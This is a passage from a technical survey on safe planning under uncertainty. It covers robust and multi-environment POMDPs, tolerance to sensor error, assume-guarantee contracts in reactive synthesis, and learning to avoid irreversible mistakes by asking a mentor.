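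Bovy and colleagues call this property *stickiness*. Under full stickiness, nature fixes all the probabilities at the start, as with the drone's dented blade. Under zero stickiness, it may pick new ones at every step, as with the wind. They also allow cases in between. For example, a municipality may try different positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and then leave the monitors in place, so the probability of detection can change during the trial but is fixed afterwards.

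If the agent sees the state and the uncertainty set is rectangular, it makes no difference whether nature must keep its choice at a state or can change it between visits. Garud Iyengar proved this in 2005 for total reward over a finite horizon and for discounted reward over an infinite horizon. Bovy and colleagues explain that such an agent doesn't need to remember how it reached a state. It can follow the same rule on every visit, so nature has no reason to change its choice there.

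With hidden state this reasoning fails, because the agent's actions depend on what it has seen before. The example that Bovy and colleagues use to prove this can be retold with two rooms and a coin that the agent never sees:

- In room P, the coin lands heads with probability p. Action a pays 200 on heads, and action b pays 100 on tails.
- In room Q, the coin lands heads with probability q. Action b pays 200 on heads, and action a pays 100 on tails.

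All other combinations give no reward, and nature chooses p and q separately, each between 0.1 and 0.9. Half the time, a green light comes on, which means the agent is in room Q. Otherwise a red light comes on, and the agent is in room P with probability 0.9 and room Q with probability 0.1.

If nature must fix p and q at the start, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ by picking a with probability ⅓ under the red light and 0.7 under the green light. The red-light cases then add 5q to the expected reward and the green-light cases subtract 5q. These terms cancel, and the reward doesn't depend on p either, so nature can't lower it by choosing different values.

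If nature may choose q again after seeing the light, it sets q to 0.1 under the red light and 0.9 under the green one, and the same policy earns only 62⅔. The agent does best to pick a with probability ⅔ under the green light, so that q no longer matters there. This raises the guarantee to 65½, still below 66⅔.

Room Q is the same state under both lights, but the agent acts differently there because its beliefs depend on the light. Nature's best choice of q therefore also depends on the light. If the agent could always see which room it was in, the light would give it no useful information, and nature would gain nothing by switching q.

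The loss from 66⅔ to 65½ is under 2 percent, but the example is meant only to prove that a difference can exist, not to measure its usual size. A longer version of the example gives about 74.0 when the choice is fixed and 70.8 when it can always change. It gives 71.9 under a rule that fixes a probability once nature's observations show that the probability may have affected a step.

A designer who isn't sure which assumption holds can safely assume that nature can change its choice. Nature could still repeat the same choice every time, so a guarantee against a changing nature also covers a fixed one. Wrongly assuming that the choice is fixed can break the guarantee, as in this example, where the guarantee was 66⅔ but the result was 62⅔.

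### Who moves first

Whether nature sees the agent's action before it chooses can matter even more. In another example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent sees the state and has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p, and action b gives a reward of 300 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

If the agent moves first, nature sets p to 0.1 after a and to 0.9 after b. Either action then succeeds with probability 0.1, so the expected reward is only 30. If nature moves first, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between a and b. The expected reward is then 0.5 × 300p + 0.5 × 300(1 − p) = 150, whatever p is.

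This example is not rectangular, because a single p governs both actions. If nature could choose each action's success rate separately, it would set both to 0.1 in advance, and the agent would get 30 in either order. Bovy and colleagues found another example, with probabilities linked across states, in which the order matters even though nature chooses independently for different actions.

When both sides move at the same time, the result is the same as when nature moves first, since neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Simultaneous moves are a reasonable model of a gust of wind, which doesn't depend on which way the drone has just turned. But a worker who can see the robot start to cross and still push the cart in front of it has the advantage of moving second, so the robot gains nothing by choosing at random.

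Published methods differ on both questions, often without stating their assumptions. Bovy and colleagues classify six of them. Four let nature change its choice and see the agent's action, while the other two make it commit at the start, before the agent acts. One of the four, by Soroush Saghafian, describes a single unknown model fixed from the start but solves the problem as though the model could change. Because methods assume different kinds of environment, two correct programs can return different guarantees from the same set of probabilities. Bovy and colleagues make the assumptions explicit by translating each version into a game between the agent and nature.

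### A few rival models

Sometimes a designer has several complete models and doesn't know which is right. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who want to protect an endangered bird but disagree about how the population would respond to each measure. A *multi-environment POMDP* is a finite list of n POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. The transitions, sensor probabilities, rewards and starting beliefs may differ. The planner looks for one policy that does as well as possible in the least favourable model:

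V* = max over σ of min over i of Vᵢ(σ)

Here Vᵢ(σ) is the expected reward of policy σ in model i. Nature picks the model once and can't switch. The fan faces either cell 1 or cell 2, which gives two models, so this method yields the correct risk of 0.03. Bovy and colleagues (2025) describe existing robust POMDP algorithms as "unsuitable or overly conservative" for such problems. Those algorithms typically assume that the sets are rectangular and that nature can change its choice, and they also include the values between the models.

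The new method adds the index of the true model to the hidden state. It needs no starting probabilities for the models, because it assumes the starting belief that is worst for the agent. The agent may then learn from its observations which model is true, and adapt. For instance, if the obstacle keeps rolling out of cell 1, the fan probably faces that cell.

The algorithm represents each deterministic policy as a list of values, one for each possible starting state. Suppose one policy earns 10 if the first expert is right and nothing if the second is, and another policy does the reverse. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 5 on average in both cases, while either policy alone could earn nothing. A *linear program*, a standard optimisation method, finds the best such mixture and the worst starting belief.

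There are usually too many policies to list, so the algorithm works with a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. It repeats three steps:

1. Use the lower bound to find the worst starting belief.
2. Search possible futures from that belief and tighten both bounds.
3. Stop if the bounds at the worst belief are close enough, and otherwise return to step 1.

Bovy and colleagues (2025) tested it on a version of *RockSample*, a standard problem in which a rover explores a grid and must work out which rocks are worth sampling. In their version, which rocks are good differs between models. On a grid three cells wide with one good rock, computing one robust policy took 2.11 times as long as solving all the models separately when there were two rocks in total. The ratio rose to 17.68 with three rocks and 65.09 with four.

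The robust policy earned nearly as much as policies made for each individual model, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong model did in the worst case. This suggests that, at least in this problem, guarding against a few specific alternative models can reduce performance only slightly.

The computing time is a more serious obstacle. The smallest version of the bird problem had three states, three actions and three experts. Solving it took about one minute when the experts disagreed only about the birds' response and 34 minutes when they also disagreed about the observations. With five states, the algorithm didn't finish within an hour. The researchers generated these instances at random and looked for hard ones, so easier problems of the same size exist. Still, these models have far fewer states than the 10,368 for which Carr and colleagues computed a single shield.

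The guarantee also covers only the models on the list. If both experts are wrong, a policy that is safe in both of their models may fail in the real world.

### How wrong can the sensor be?

Robust planning requires the designer to give a range of probabilities before looking for a policy. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start with a finished policy and ask how inaccurate the sensor model could be before the policy performs unacceptably. Engineers may find this easier to use, because they can test whether a camera's error rate is within a given margin even if nobody knew the right range during design.

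Let O₀ be the original sensor model, V(σ, O) the value of policy σ under sensor model O, and Δ the largest acceptable loss. The tolerance is the largest δ for which

V(σ, O₀) − V(σ, O′) ≤ Δ for every O′ within δ of O₀

"Within δ" means that no sensor probability differs from the original by more than δ. If the value is the probability of avoiding a collision, the designer can set Δ so that a policy with a 99.5 percent chance of success in the original model must still have at least a 99 percent chance. The tolerance is then how far the sensor probabilities can drift before that guarantee no longer holds.

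A larger δ gives nature more sensor models to choose from, so the worst-case value can only fall or stay the same. The algorithm can therefore use binary search to find the largest δ at which the loss is still acceptable. For example, it tries δ = 0.5, then 0.75 if the loss is acceptable or 0.25 if it isn't, and continues until it reaches the required precision. Checking one policy this way is much easier than finding the best one, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP over an unlimited horizon.

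Kraske and colleagues tried the method on policies for three standard problems. In *Tiger*, an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In *Baby*, a carer judges from a baby's crying whether it is hungry. The third is *RockSample* on a grid five cells wide. The table gives the tolerance for three levels of acceptable loss, as a share of the policy's original value.

| Problem | 5 percent loss | 25 percent loss | 85 percent loss |
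|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| RockSample | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | any error |

The Tiger policy could lose 5 percent of its value if the sensor probabilities are wrong by 0.3 percentage points. The RockSample policy tolerates an error about 45 times as large, and it would lose no more than 35 percent even with the worst sensor. As a check, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random sensor models within each tolerance and found none that caused a larger loss than the method predicted.

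The method has one version for a fixed sensor error and another for an error that can vary with the agent's history. A rover example shows why they differ. The rover can drive through sand that is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures grain size, then texture.

Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should stay out. If the rover correctly reads "large", the dangerous mistake is to read "smooth" next. If it has already misread the size as "small", the dangerous reading is "angular", even though that is correct. An error that depends on the previous reading can make both of these dangerous readings more likely, but a fixed error can't, because a sensor that reports "smooth" more often reports "angular" less often. For a loss of 10 percent, the tolerance is 0.1078 if the error is fixed and 0.1006 if it can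 vary.

As in a robust POMDP, the varying error gives the more cautious answer, and it is also much faster to compute. For a version of Tiger with 14 states, this calculation took about a hundredth of a second, whereas the one for a fixed error ran out of memory. For a RockSample problem with 16,385 states, the varying-error calculation took about half an hour. A designer with a large model can therefore compute the cautious tolerance and rely on it whether the error is fixed or varies.

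The method can also help a designer choose between policies that look equally good. In a factory example, one policy assumes that an inspection machine is 99 percent accurate, and the other assumes about 90 percent. Each accepts roughly 1 in 100 faulty parts when its machine performs as expected. But the second policy tolerates considerably more measurement error before it exceeds a given limit on accepted faulty parts, as long as that limit is below about half of them.

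Kraske and colleagues hold the transition probabilities fixed, so a rover whose wheels slip more than expected may perform worse than the calculated bound even if its sensors are within tolerance. They also assume that any observation with probability zero in the original model keeps probability zero. If ice on a camera's lens produces a blank picture that the model rules out, the policy may have no action specified for it, and the calculated tolerance doesn't apply.

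## Requiring the environment to keep a contract

A designer can also write a contract that specifies how the environment must behave, and prove safety only for the case where the environment meets it. In the warehouse, the contract might forbid the worker to push the cart into the passage while the robot is there. If the worker does so anyway, the guarantee does not apply and the robot may collide.

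The list of moves an adversary is allowed is already a simple contract, because it limits the environment at each step. A fuller contract can also depend on what the agent has done, and can require something to happen eventually. Its main advantage is that its clauses can be assigned to someone to keep. The warehouse manager can give them to the worker as instructions, and a carmaker can give each supplier the clauses that the other suppliers' parts rely on. Traffic rules work similarly, since a driver at a green light relies on others to stop at red.

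### Building a controller from a formula

*Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification of what it must achieve. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. A synthesis algorithm either produces a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists.

Designers usually write the specification in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which describes infinite runs with a few operators:

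- G p: p holds at every step from now on.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p W q: p holds until q does, or forever if q never does.

GF p therefore means that p holds again and again without end. A specification with a contract has the form

Assumption → Guarantee

which reads "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds".

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called *GR(1)*, short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, describe it as efficient to solve and still able to express many important properties. A GR(1) specification has this shape:

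(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₙ)

The left side describes the environment and the right side the system, meaning the agent's controller. Each side has three kinds of clause, shown here for the warehouse:

| Clause | Worker's side | Robot's side |
|---|---|---|
| θ, true at the start | the cart is behind the shelf | the robot is outside the passage |
| ρ, true at every step | the cart does not enter while the robot is in the passage | the robot does not enter while the cart is in the passage |
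| J or K, true again and again | the passage is clear | the robot is on the far side |

In words, if the environment starts correctly, obeys its rules at every step and keeps bringing about each J, then the system starts correctly, obeys its own rules and keeps bringing about each K.

The θ and ρ clauses are safety properties, and the J and K clauses are liveness properties. A J clause can help the robot get across, but if the worker promises only that the passage will be clear again and again, the worker can cause a collision first and clear the passage afterwards. So a proof that the robot never collides has to rely on the θ and ρ clauses, unless a collision would prevent the environment from keeping its J clauses.

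### Winning by forcing a breach

A specification of the form "the assumption implies the guarantee" is true whenever the assumption is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making the environment break the assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, then injures a player in the last few minutes.

Suppose the worker rings a bell whenever a cart needs to get through, and the robot should then make way. If r means that the bell rings and g means that the robot makes way, one of Bloem and colleagues' examples becomes

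(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The worker must ring again and again, but must wait each time until the robot has made way. In return, the robot must make way one step after every ring.

A robot that never makes way satisfies this formula. After the first ring, the worker violates the second clause by ringing again or the first by staying silent forever. Either way the assumption is false, so the formula requires nothing of the robot. A helpful robot also satisfies the formula, so the synthesis algorithm has no basis for choosing it over the unhelpful one.

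GR(1) algorithms prevent this particular trick by using a stricter reading, in which the system must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. One step after the first ring, the worker has broken no such rule, so the robot has to make way. But if the robot only has to make way eventually, as in G(r → F g), it can still stall forever, because no single step breaks a rule.

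### Four aims for a controller

Bloem and colleagues argue that a correct implication is only one of four things a designer should want:

- *Be Correct!* Meet the guarantee whenever the environment meets the assumption.
- *Don't be Lazy!* Meet the guarantee as well as possible even when the assumption fails.
- *Never Give Up!* If the guarantee can't be enforced against every behaviour, still try, since the environment may not do its worst.
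- *Cooperate!* Where possible, let the environment keep its side or help it to do so.

They illustrate the second and third aims with a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the environment has broken the contract, and a controller built from the implication may stop serving planes altogether. Responding a little more slowly or turning one plane away would be better. The controller might even serve all of them on time, provided they don't all declare an emergency at the same time.

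None of the methods that Bloem and colleagues surveyed met all four aims. Some controllers can tolerate up to k breaches of the step-by-step rules between periods without breaches, if those periods are long enough for the controller to recover. Others keep the damage in proportion to the breach. But most of these methods still plan for the worst case, so they may achieve less than they could when the environment is cooperative.

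### A contract the environment can always keep

The bell contract was faulty from the start, because the worker's ability to keep it depended on the robot. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, exclude such contracts by definition. A formula counts as an environment assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does:

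there is a σₑ such that, for every σₐ, the run of σₐ and σₑ satisfies the assumption

Here σₑ is a strategy for the environment and σₐ is one for the agent. "The robot will eventually press the button" fails this test because only the robot can make it true. The bell contract also fails, but the designer can repair it by requiring the worker to keep ringing only if the robot keeps making way. A worker can always comply by ringing once and then waiting for the robot to make way. If it never does, the worker has still kept the contract and the robot has failed to meet its guarantee.

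The agent then has to reach its goal against every environment strategy that keeps the contract whatever the agent does. Satisfying the implication is slightly stricter, because the agent must also reach its goal when the environment keeps the contract only because this agent happened to act conveniently. Aminof and colleagues (2018) prove that any agent strategy that satisfies the implication also meets the weaker requirement. The reverse can fail, but if some strategy meets the weaker requirement, then some strategy, possibly a different one, satisfies the implication. Designers can therefore keep using ordinary synthesis algorithms, as long as they first check that the environment can always comply.

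Later papers keep this condition. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for contracts and tasks that require either that something eventually happens or that something always holds. *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues) divides the environment into several agents and the world they share. The planner assumes that each of the other agents follows some strategy guaranteed to achieve that agent's specification. In both papers the worst-case time remains doubly exponential, as in ordinary synthesis.

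### Computing a contract

Designers often discover that they need a contract when a synthesis tool reports that no controller exists. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes this happening during hardware specification. In a simplified version of the problem, a controller had to eventually grant every request, but could not give a grant in the step after a cancel signal. This is impossible if the environment always sends "cancel".

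They could have assumed that the environment never cancels, but the resulting controller would ignore the signal. Assuming that the environment repeatedly stops cancelling is weaker, but it constrains the environment even when nobody has made a request. They tried several more formulas and concluded that it is hard to define the weakest desirable assumption.

Their algorithm works on a graph in which each node is a situation and each arrow is a move by the controller or the environment. It has two steps:

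1. Find every situation from which the two sides could still meet the specification by cooperating. Forbid every environment move that leads out of this set.
2. Put fairness conditions on some of the remaining environment moves. If the environment gets the chance to make such a move infinitely often, it must make it infinitely often.

The first step removes as few moves as possible, but the removals must suffice from every situation in the set and must not exclude a move that could still be part of a safe run. The second condition matters because removing fewer moves can be worse. In one example, removing either of two moves would have been enough, but removing only one would also have limited what the controller could do, so the algorithm removes both.

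This step takes polynomial time. The second step is harder because finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for all large graphs. Chatterjee and colleagues (2008) instead find a set from which no move can be dropped. They start with a fairness condition on every environment move and go through the conditions one by one, removing each if the controller can still succeed with those that remain.

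One can check whether a set of fair moves is sufficient by choosing among them at random and testing whether the controller then succeeds with probability 1. This works because a random choice repeated forever almost surely produces every option infinitely often. If the goal is to keep returning to certain situations, each check takes quadratic time.

If the robot in the warehouse passage can see the cart, the only environment move that makes its task impossible is pushing the cart into the robot as it crosses. The algorithm's first step forbids this move, so the robot can cross at once and needs no fairness conditions.

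A second contract would work. The worker may push the cart whenever he likes, but has to do so eventually, and the robot waits until the cart has gone by. The algorithm does not find this contract, because it forbids the dangerous push before it considers fairness. But the second contract may be easier to keep, because a worker who can't see round the shelf can keep the first one only by never pushing the cart.

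### Leaving room for cooperation

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, set three requirements for a computed assumption:

- *Sufficient*: the system can succeed from every situation in which cooperation could succeed.
- *Implementable*: the environment can comply whatever the system does.
- *Permissive*: every run that meets the system's goal also satisfies the assumption.

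The third requirement matters when another designer has to build the environment's side, because a clause that excludes some successful runs may exclude the only ones that suit both designers. At the passage, the clause "never push the cart into a crossing robot" is permissive because no successful run contains a collision. The clause "push the cart eventually" is not permissive, because it excludes a successful run in which the robot crosses while the cart stays behind the shelf.

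Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from three templates. The first forbids the environment from ever making a certain move. The second allows it to make a certain move only finitely often. The third applies to a group of moves, and requires that if the environment keeps getting the chance to make some move from the group, it keeps making at least one move from the group. On a graph with n situations, their algorithm takes time proportional to at most n⁴. It avoids the NP-hard problem because it does not look for the smallest assumption.

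A permissive contract allows every successful run, but this isn't evidence that the environment will keep it. At the passage, the permissive contract would be the harder one for a worker behind the shelf to follow.

Researchers also disagree about how to compare contracts. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2016) objects to counting forbidden moves, since one ban can make a whole part of the graph unreachable. He instead calls one contract weaker than another if it allows more runs. Under this definition there can be infinitely many best contracts, none weaker than the others, so he suggests that designers choose among them by giving examples of runs that the controller should allow.

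Contracts written by hand may also contain unnecessary clauses. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* presents a method for finding a smaller set of clauses that still suffices and from which none can be removed. A controller built from this set meets its guarantees in more environments.

### Two controllers that rely on each other

When one team builds both sides, each controller is part of the other's environment. *Assume-guarantee synthesis*, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2007, looks for a pair of controllers P₁ and P₂ with specifications φ₁ and φ₂. As Bloem and colleagues explain, the pair must meet two conditions:

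1. P₁ and P₂ together satisfy φ₁ ∧ φ₂.
2. P₁ satisfies φ₂ → φ₁ whatever replaces P₂, and P₂ satisfies φ₁ → φ₂ whatever replaces P₁.

The second condition alone is too weak. Suppose two robots at opposite ends of a passage must each go through eventually, but each waits for the other to go first. Both implications are true, but the robots wait forever. The first condition rules out this pair.

The second condition allows a company to replace one controller without rebuilding the other. For example, suppose the first robot must flash a light repeatedly, but never in two consecutive steps, and the second must flash exactly one step after the first. If the first robot flashes every third step, the second could also flash every third step, offset by one. But this would fail after an update that makes the first robot flash every second step. If the second robot instead watches the first one's light,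 it works with every permitted version of the first.

Now suppose the second robot must also never stay dark for two steps in a row. The two robots can manage this if the first one flashes every second step. But no assume-guarantee solution exists, because the first robot's specification also allows it to flash less often.

*Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) uses permissive assumptions to negotiate such contracts between components. An algorithm computes what each component needs from the others and refines these requirements until each component has a contract. Designers can then build the components separately. Nayak also applies this approach to robots that work with people. The robot adapts to the person's actions where it can and asks for cooperation only when it needs it.

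### Fairness and adversaries

Planners often assume fairness even when nobody has computed a contract. Fairness means that if the agent keeps repeating an action in the same situation, each of the action's possible outcomes eventually occurs. Under this assumption, a robot that keeps trying to pick up a slippery box will eventually succeed, if success is possible.

Brenguier gives the example of a program that sends packets over an unreliable network and repeats each packet until it receives an acknowledgement. If the network may lose every packet from some point on, no program can guarantee progress. This simple protocol works under the assumption that a packet sent repeatedly will eventually be acknowledged. A designer could make the stronger assumption that the network never loses two packets in a row, but would then have no guarantee after a longer failure.

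If losses are independent and each packet has a 10 percent chance of getting through, the fairness assumption holds with probability 1. But someone who jams the network can block every packet. Fairness passes Aminof and colleagues' test because an adversary could keep it, but an adversary has no reason to. Even an adversary who kept it could delay the successful packet for any finite time, so fairness doesn't guarantee delivery by any deadline.

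Fairness is also weaker than randomness. Aminof and colleagues (2018) note that the two lead to the same results when the agent only has to reach a given state, but can differ for more complex goals. Suppose a robot needs three clear pictures in a row from a camera that sometimes produces blurred ones. If each picture is clear with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the robot will almost surely get them. But a camera that produces two clear pictures, then two blurred ones, and repeats this forever will never produce three clear ones in a row. This camera is still fair, because clear and blurred pictures are each followed sometimes by a clear one and sometimes by a blurred one.

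### Clauses about things the agent cannot see

The algorithms above are designed for controllers that see the whole state, an assumption Aminof and colleagues (2025) make explicit for theirs. With hidden state, an agent can track its belief support as before, adding only states that the environment could have reached without breaking the contract. If the environment breaks a clause and the agent doesn't observe it, the support may no longer contain the true state.

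In the row of five cells, suppose the contract says that the obstacle moves at most one cell per step. The robot sees the obstacle in cell 1. In the next step the obstacle breaks the contract and jumps to cell 3, while the robot's only working sensor covers cell 2. The robot infers from the contract that the obstacle is in cell 1 or 2. The sensor correctly shows that cell 2 is empty, which leaves only cell 1, so the robot crosses at cell 3 and hits the obstacle if it is still there. Without the sensor reading, the robot would have kept cell 2 in its support and waited.

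A camera that covered the whole row would have shown the obstacle in cell 3. No permitted move could have put it there, so the support would have become empty and the robot would have detected that something in its model was wrong. An agent can detect a breach only if the breach produces an observation that is impossible under the contract. A designer can make detection more likely by writing clauses about things the agent can observe, or by adding sensors for the rest.

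Bloem and colleagues point out that there is no moment at which anyone can observe that a liveness clause has been broken. Even perfect sensors therefore cannot detect a breach unless the designer gives the clause a deadline.

The environment may also have a limited view, but the test of whether it can always comply lets its strategy depend on everything the agent has done. Brenguier gives the example of a program that reads its inputs from a file that was on the disk before the program started, so the inputs can't depend on the program's outputs. For such an environment, he recommends assumptions that mention only the inputs. Similarly, a worker who can't see the robot could be asked to push the cart through before noon, but not to push it only when the robot is out of the way.

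Hidden state also undermines the link between contracts and ordinary synthesis. A strategy exists in Aminof and colleagues' sense only if one exists for the implication, but the proof of this relies on *determinacy*, the property that one side or the other always has a winning strategy. Determinacy can fail when a player doesn't see everything, and *Synthesis under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) leaves open what happens then.

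A small, artificial example shows how the link can break. The worker leaves a cart in the depot, the left aisle or the right aisle, and then the robot picks an aisle without seeing the cart. The contract allows a cart in an aisle only if the robot picks that aisle. The worker can't know which aisle the robot will pick, so only leaving the cart in the depot is certain to comply. The robot is therefore safe in either aisle against every worker who is certain to comply.

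The implication also applies when the worker complies by luck. If the worker leaves the cart in the left aisle and the robot picks left, the worker has kept the contract and the robot collides with the cart. The same can happen on the right, so no policy satisfies the implication, and an ordinary synthesis tool would report that no controller exists. If the robot could see the cart, it could pick the other aisle, which would avoid the collision and also put the worker in breach of the contract.

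Aminof and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that when several controllers have to cooperate and each sees only part of the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable controllers exist. If the controllers can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees, an algorithm exists, but its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

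## Learning an environment that is not known in advance

Someone has to write a list of moves, a range of probabilities or a contract before the agent starts work, and may not know enough to get it right. Many researchers would rather the agent learn how its surroundings behave, from recordings or its own experience. A robot that has watched thousands of carts go by could plan around what carts in that warehouse actually do. It might also avoid freezing in a crowd, because recordings show that people make room.

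But agents often learn by making mistakes, and some mistakes leave no chance to do better next time.

### Two worlds and two buttons

Suppose a learner has to press one of two buttons. In world A, the left button is fatal and the right one is harmless. In world B, it is the other way round. Nothing the learner has seen so far indicates which world it is in.

Let p be the probability that the learner presses the left button. The learner dies with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly ½ in both worlds, which is the best possible worst case. If there are k buttons and only one is safe, the worst-case probability of death is at least 1 − 1/k.

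The learner can distinguish the two worlds only by what it observes after pressing a button, so a better algorithm doesn't help. Before the press, the belief support contains both worlds, and a shield would block both buttons because each is unsafe in at least one of them. If the learner may also refuse to press, it can stay safe by refusing forever, but then it never learns which world it is in.

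Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The paper groups solutions by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, that it has enough prior knowledge, or that somebody can help it.

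Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This is reasonable in a simulator, which the programmer can restart, but on a real road, no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for a crash.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result about traps. It concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that they eventually do as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate:

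V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1, in every computable environment

Here h is the history so far, V(h) is the agent's expected future reward, and V*(h) is the highest expected future reward any policy could achieve from h. Both values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

This requirement seems modest because it ignores everything the agent has already lost. Even an agent in a trap satisfies it, since no other policy would do better from there.

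The theorem assumes "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. Under this assumption, for any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. E is *accessible* if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would cause E with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

Now let E be the agent's destruction. The theorem implies that the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues regard that loss as incapacitation for a capable agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person some capacity for self-harm.

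The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but gives maximal reward forever after one more try.
2. An agent that never tried again would do badly in that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to try again. This holds for every n, so it tries infinitely often if the opportunity keeps arising.
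3. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

Similarly, if an agent becomes optimal only on average over time, E either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them, when he was young, couldn't rule out that he would fly if he jumped off something high enough, but he never tested it. A safe learner also has to leave some dangerous possibilities untested, and so has to give up any claim to asymptotic optimality. Its designer then needs some other reason to expect it to perform well.

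### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows which button is fatal solves the problem immediately by telling the agent. But if the mentor has to answer at every step, the agent saves them little work, so it also has to learn when to ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that works for T steps. At each step t it sees an input xₜ, such as a picture encoded as n numbers, and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor and copies the answer. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe on input x, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If m(x) is the mentor's action, the agent's *regret* is

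R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

The agent never observes the probabilities μₜ. As T grows, its expected regret and the share of steps on which it asks should both tend to zero.

To apply an answer to a new input, the agent needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

| μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

In words, using the mentor's answer for x′ on a similar input x adds little risk.

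They prove that if this assumption is the only restriction on the mentor's policy, any agent whose share of questions tends to zero has a worst-case expected regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections and picks the safe action separately in each, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L = 1. Each wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

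For a positive result, the agent also has to know a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. There are two versions of this condition:

- The class has finite *VC dimension* d, and the inputs are σ-smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every combination of two actions. Inputs are σ-smooth if no set of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.
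- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension* d, a stricter measure for inputs that arrive one at a time. An adversary may then choose the inputs freely, and σ plays no role.

In either case, if the agent has two actions, there is an algorithm with

E[R] = O( (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T )

E[questions] = O( T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ) )

where D is the largest distance between two inputs. Plaut and colleagues (2024) extend the result to more than two actions.

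The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and normally follows it. Before it takes an action, it looks for a similar earlier input on which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The algorithm rarely makes mistakes because of what it has learned, and this check keeps the risk from each one small.

These rates can be very slow. With n = 10, T has to grow about two-million-fold to halve the factor T^(−1/21). After a million steps, T^(41/42) is still 72 percent of T. These are upper bounds with the constants left out, so an actual agent may do better, but they offer little assurance to someone planning to supervise a robot for a month.

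The 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues also covers reward. In environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets, their agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the rate at which it asks questions tends to zero. This guarantee requires similar conditions, including local generalization.

All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

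Hidden state creates a further difficulty because the theorem requires the mentor's action m(x) to depend only on what the agent also sees. Suppose a mentor watches the warehouse through a second camera that shows what is behind the shelf. She may tell the robot to cross in one case and wait in another, even though the robot's own camera shows the same picture in both. If the robot applies her first answer to the second case, it may hit a cart. The theorem would apply if she judged from the robot's pictures, or if the robot also received hers.

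### Relying on a prior

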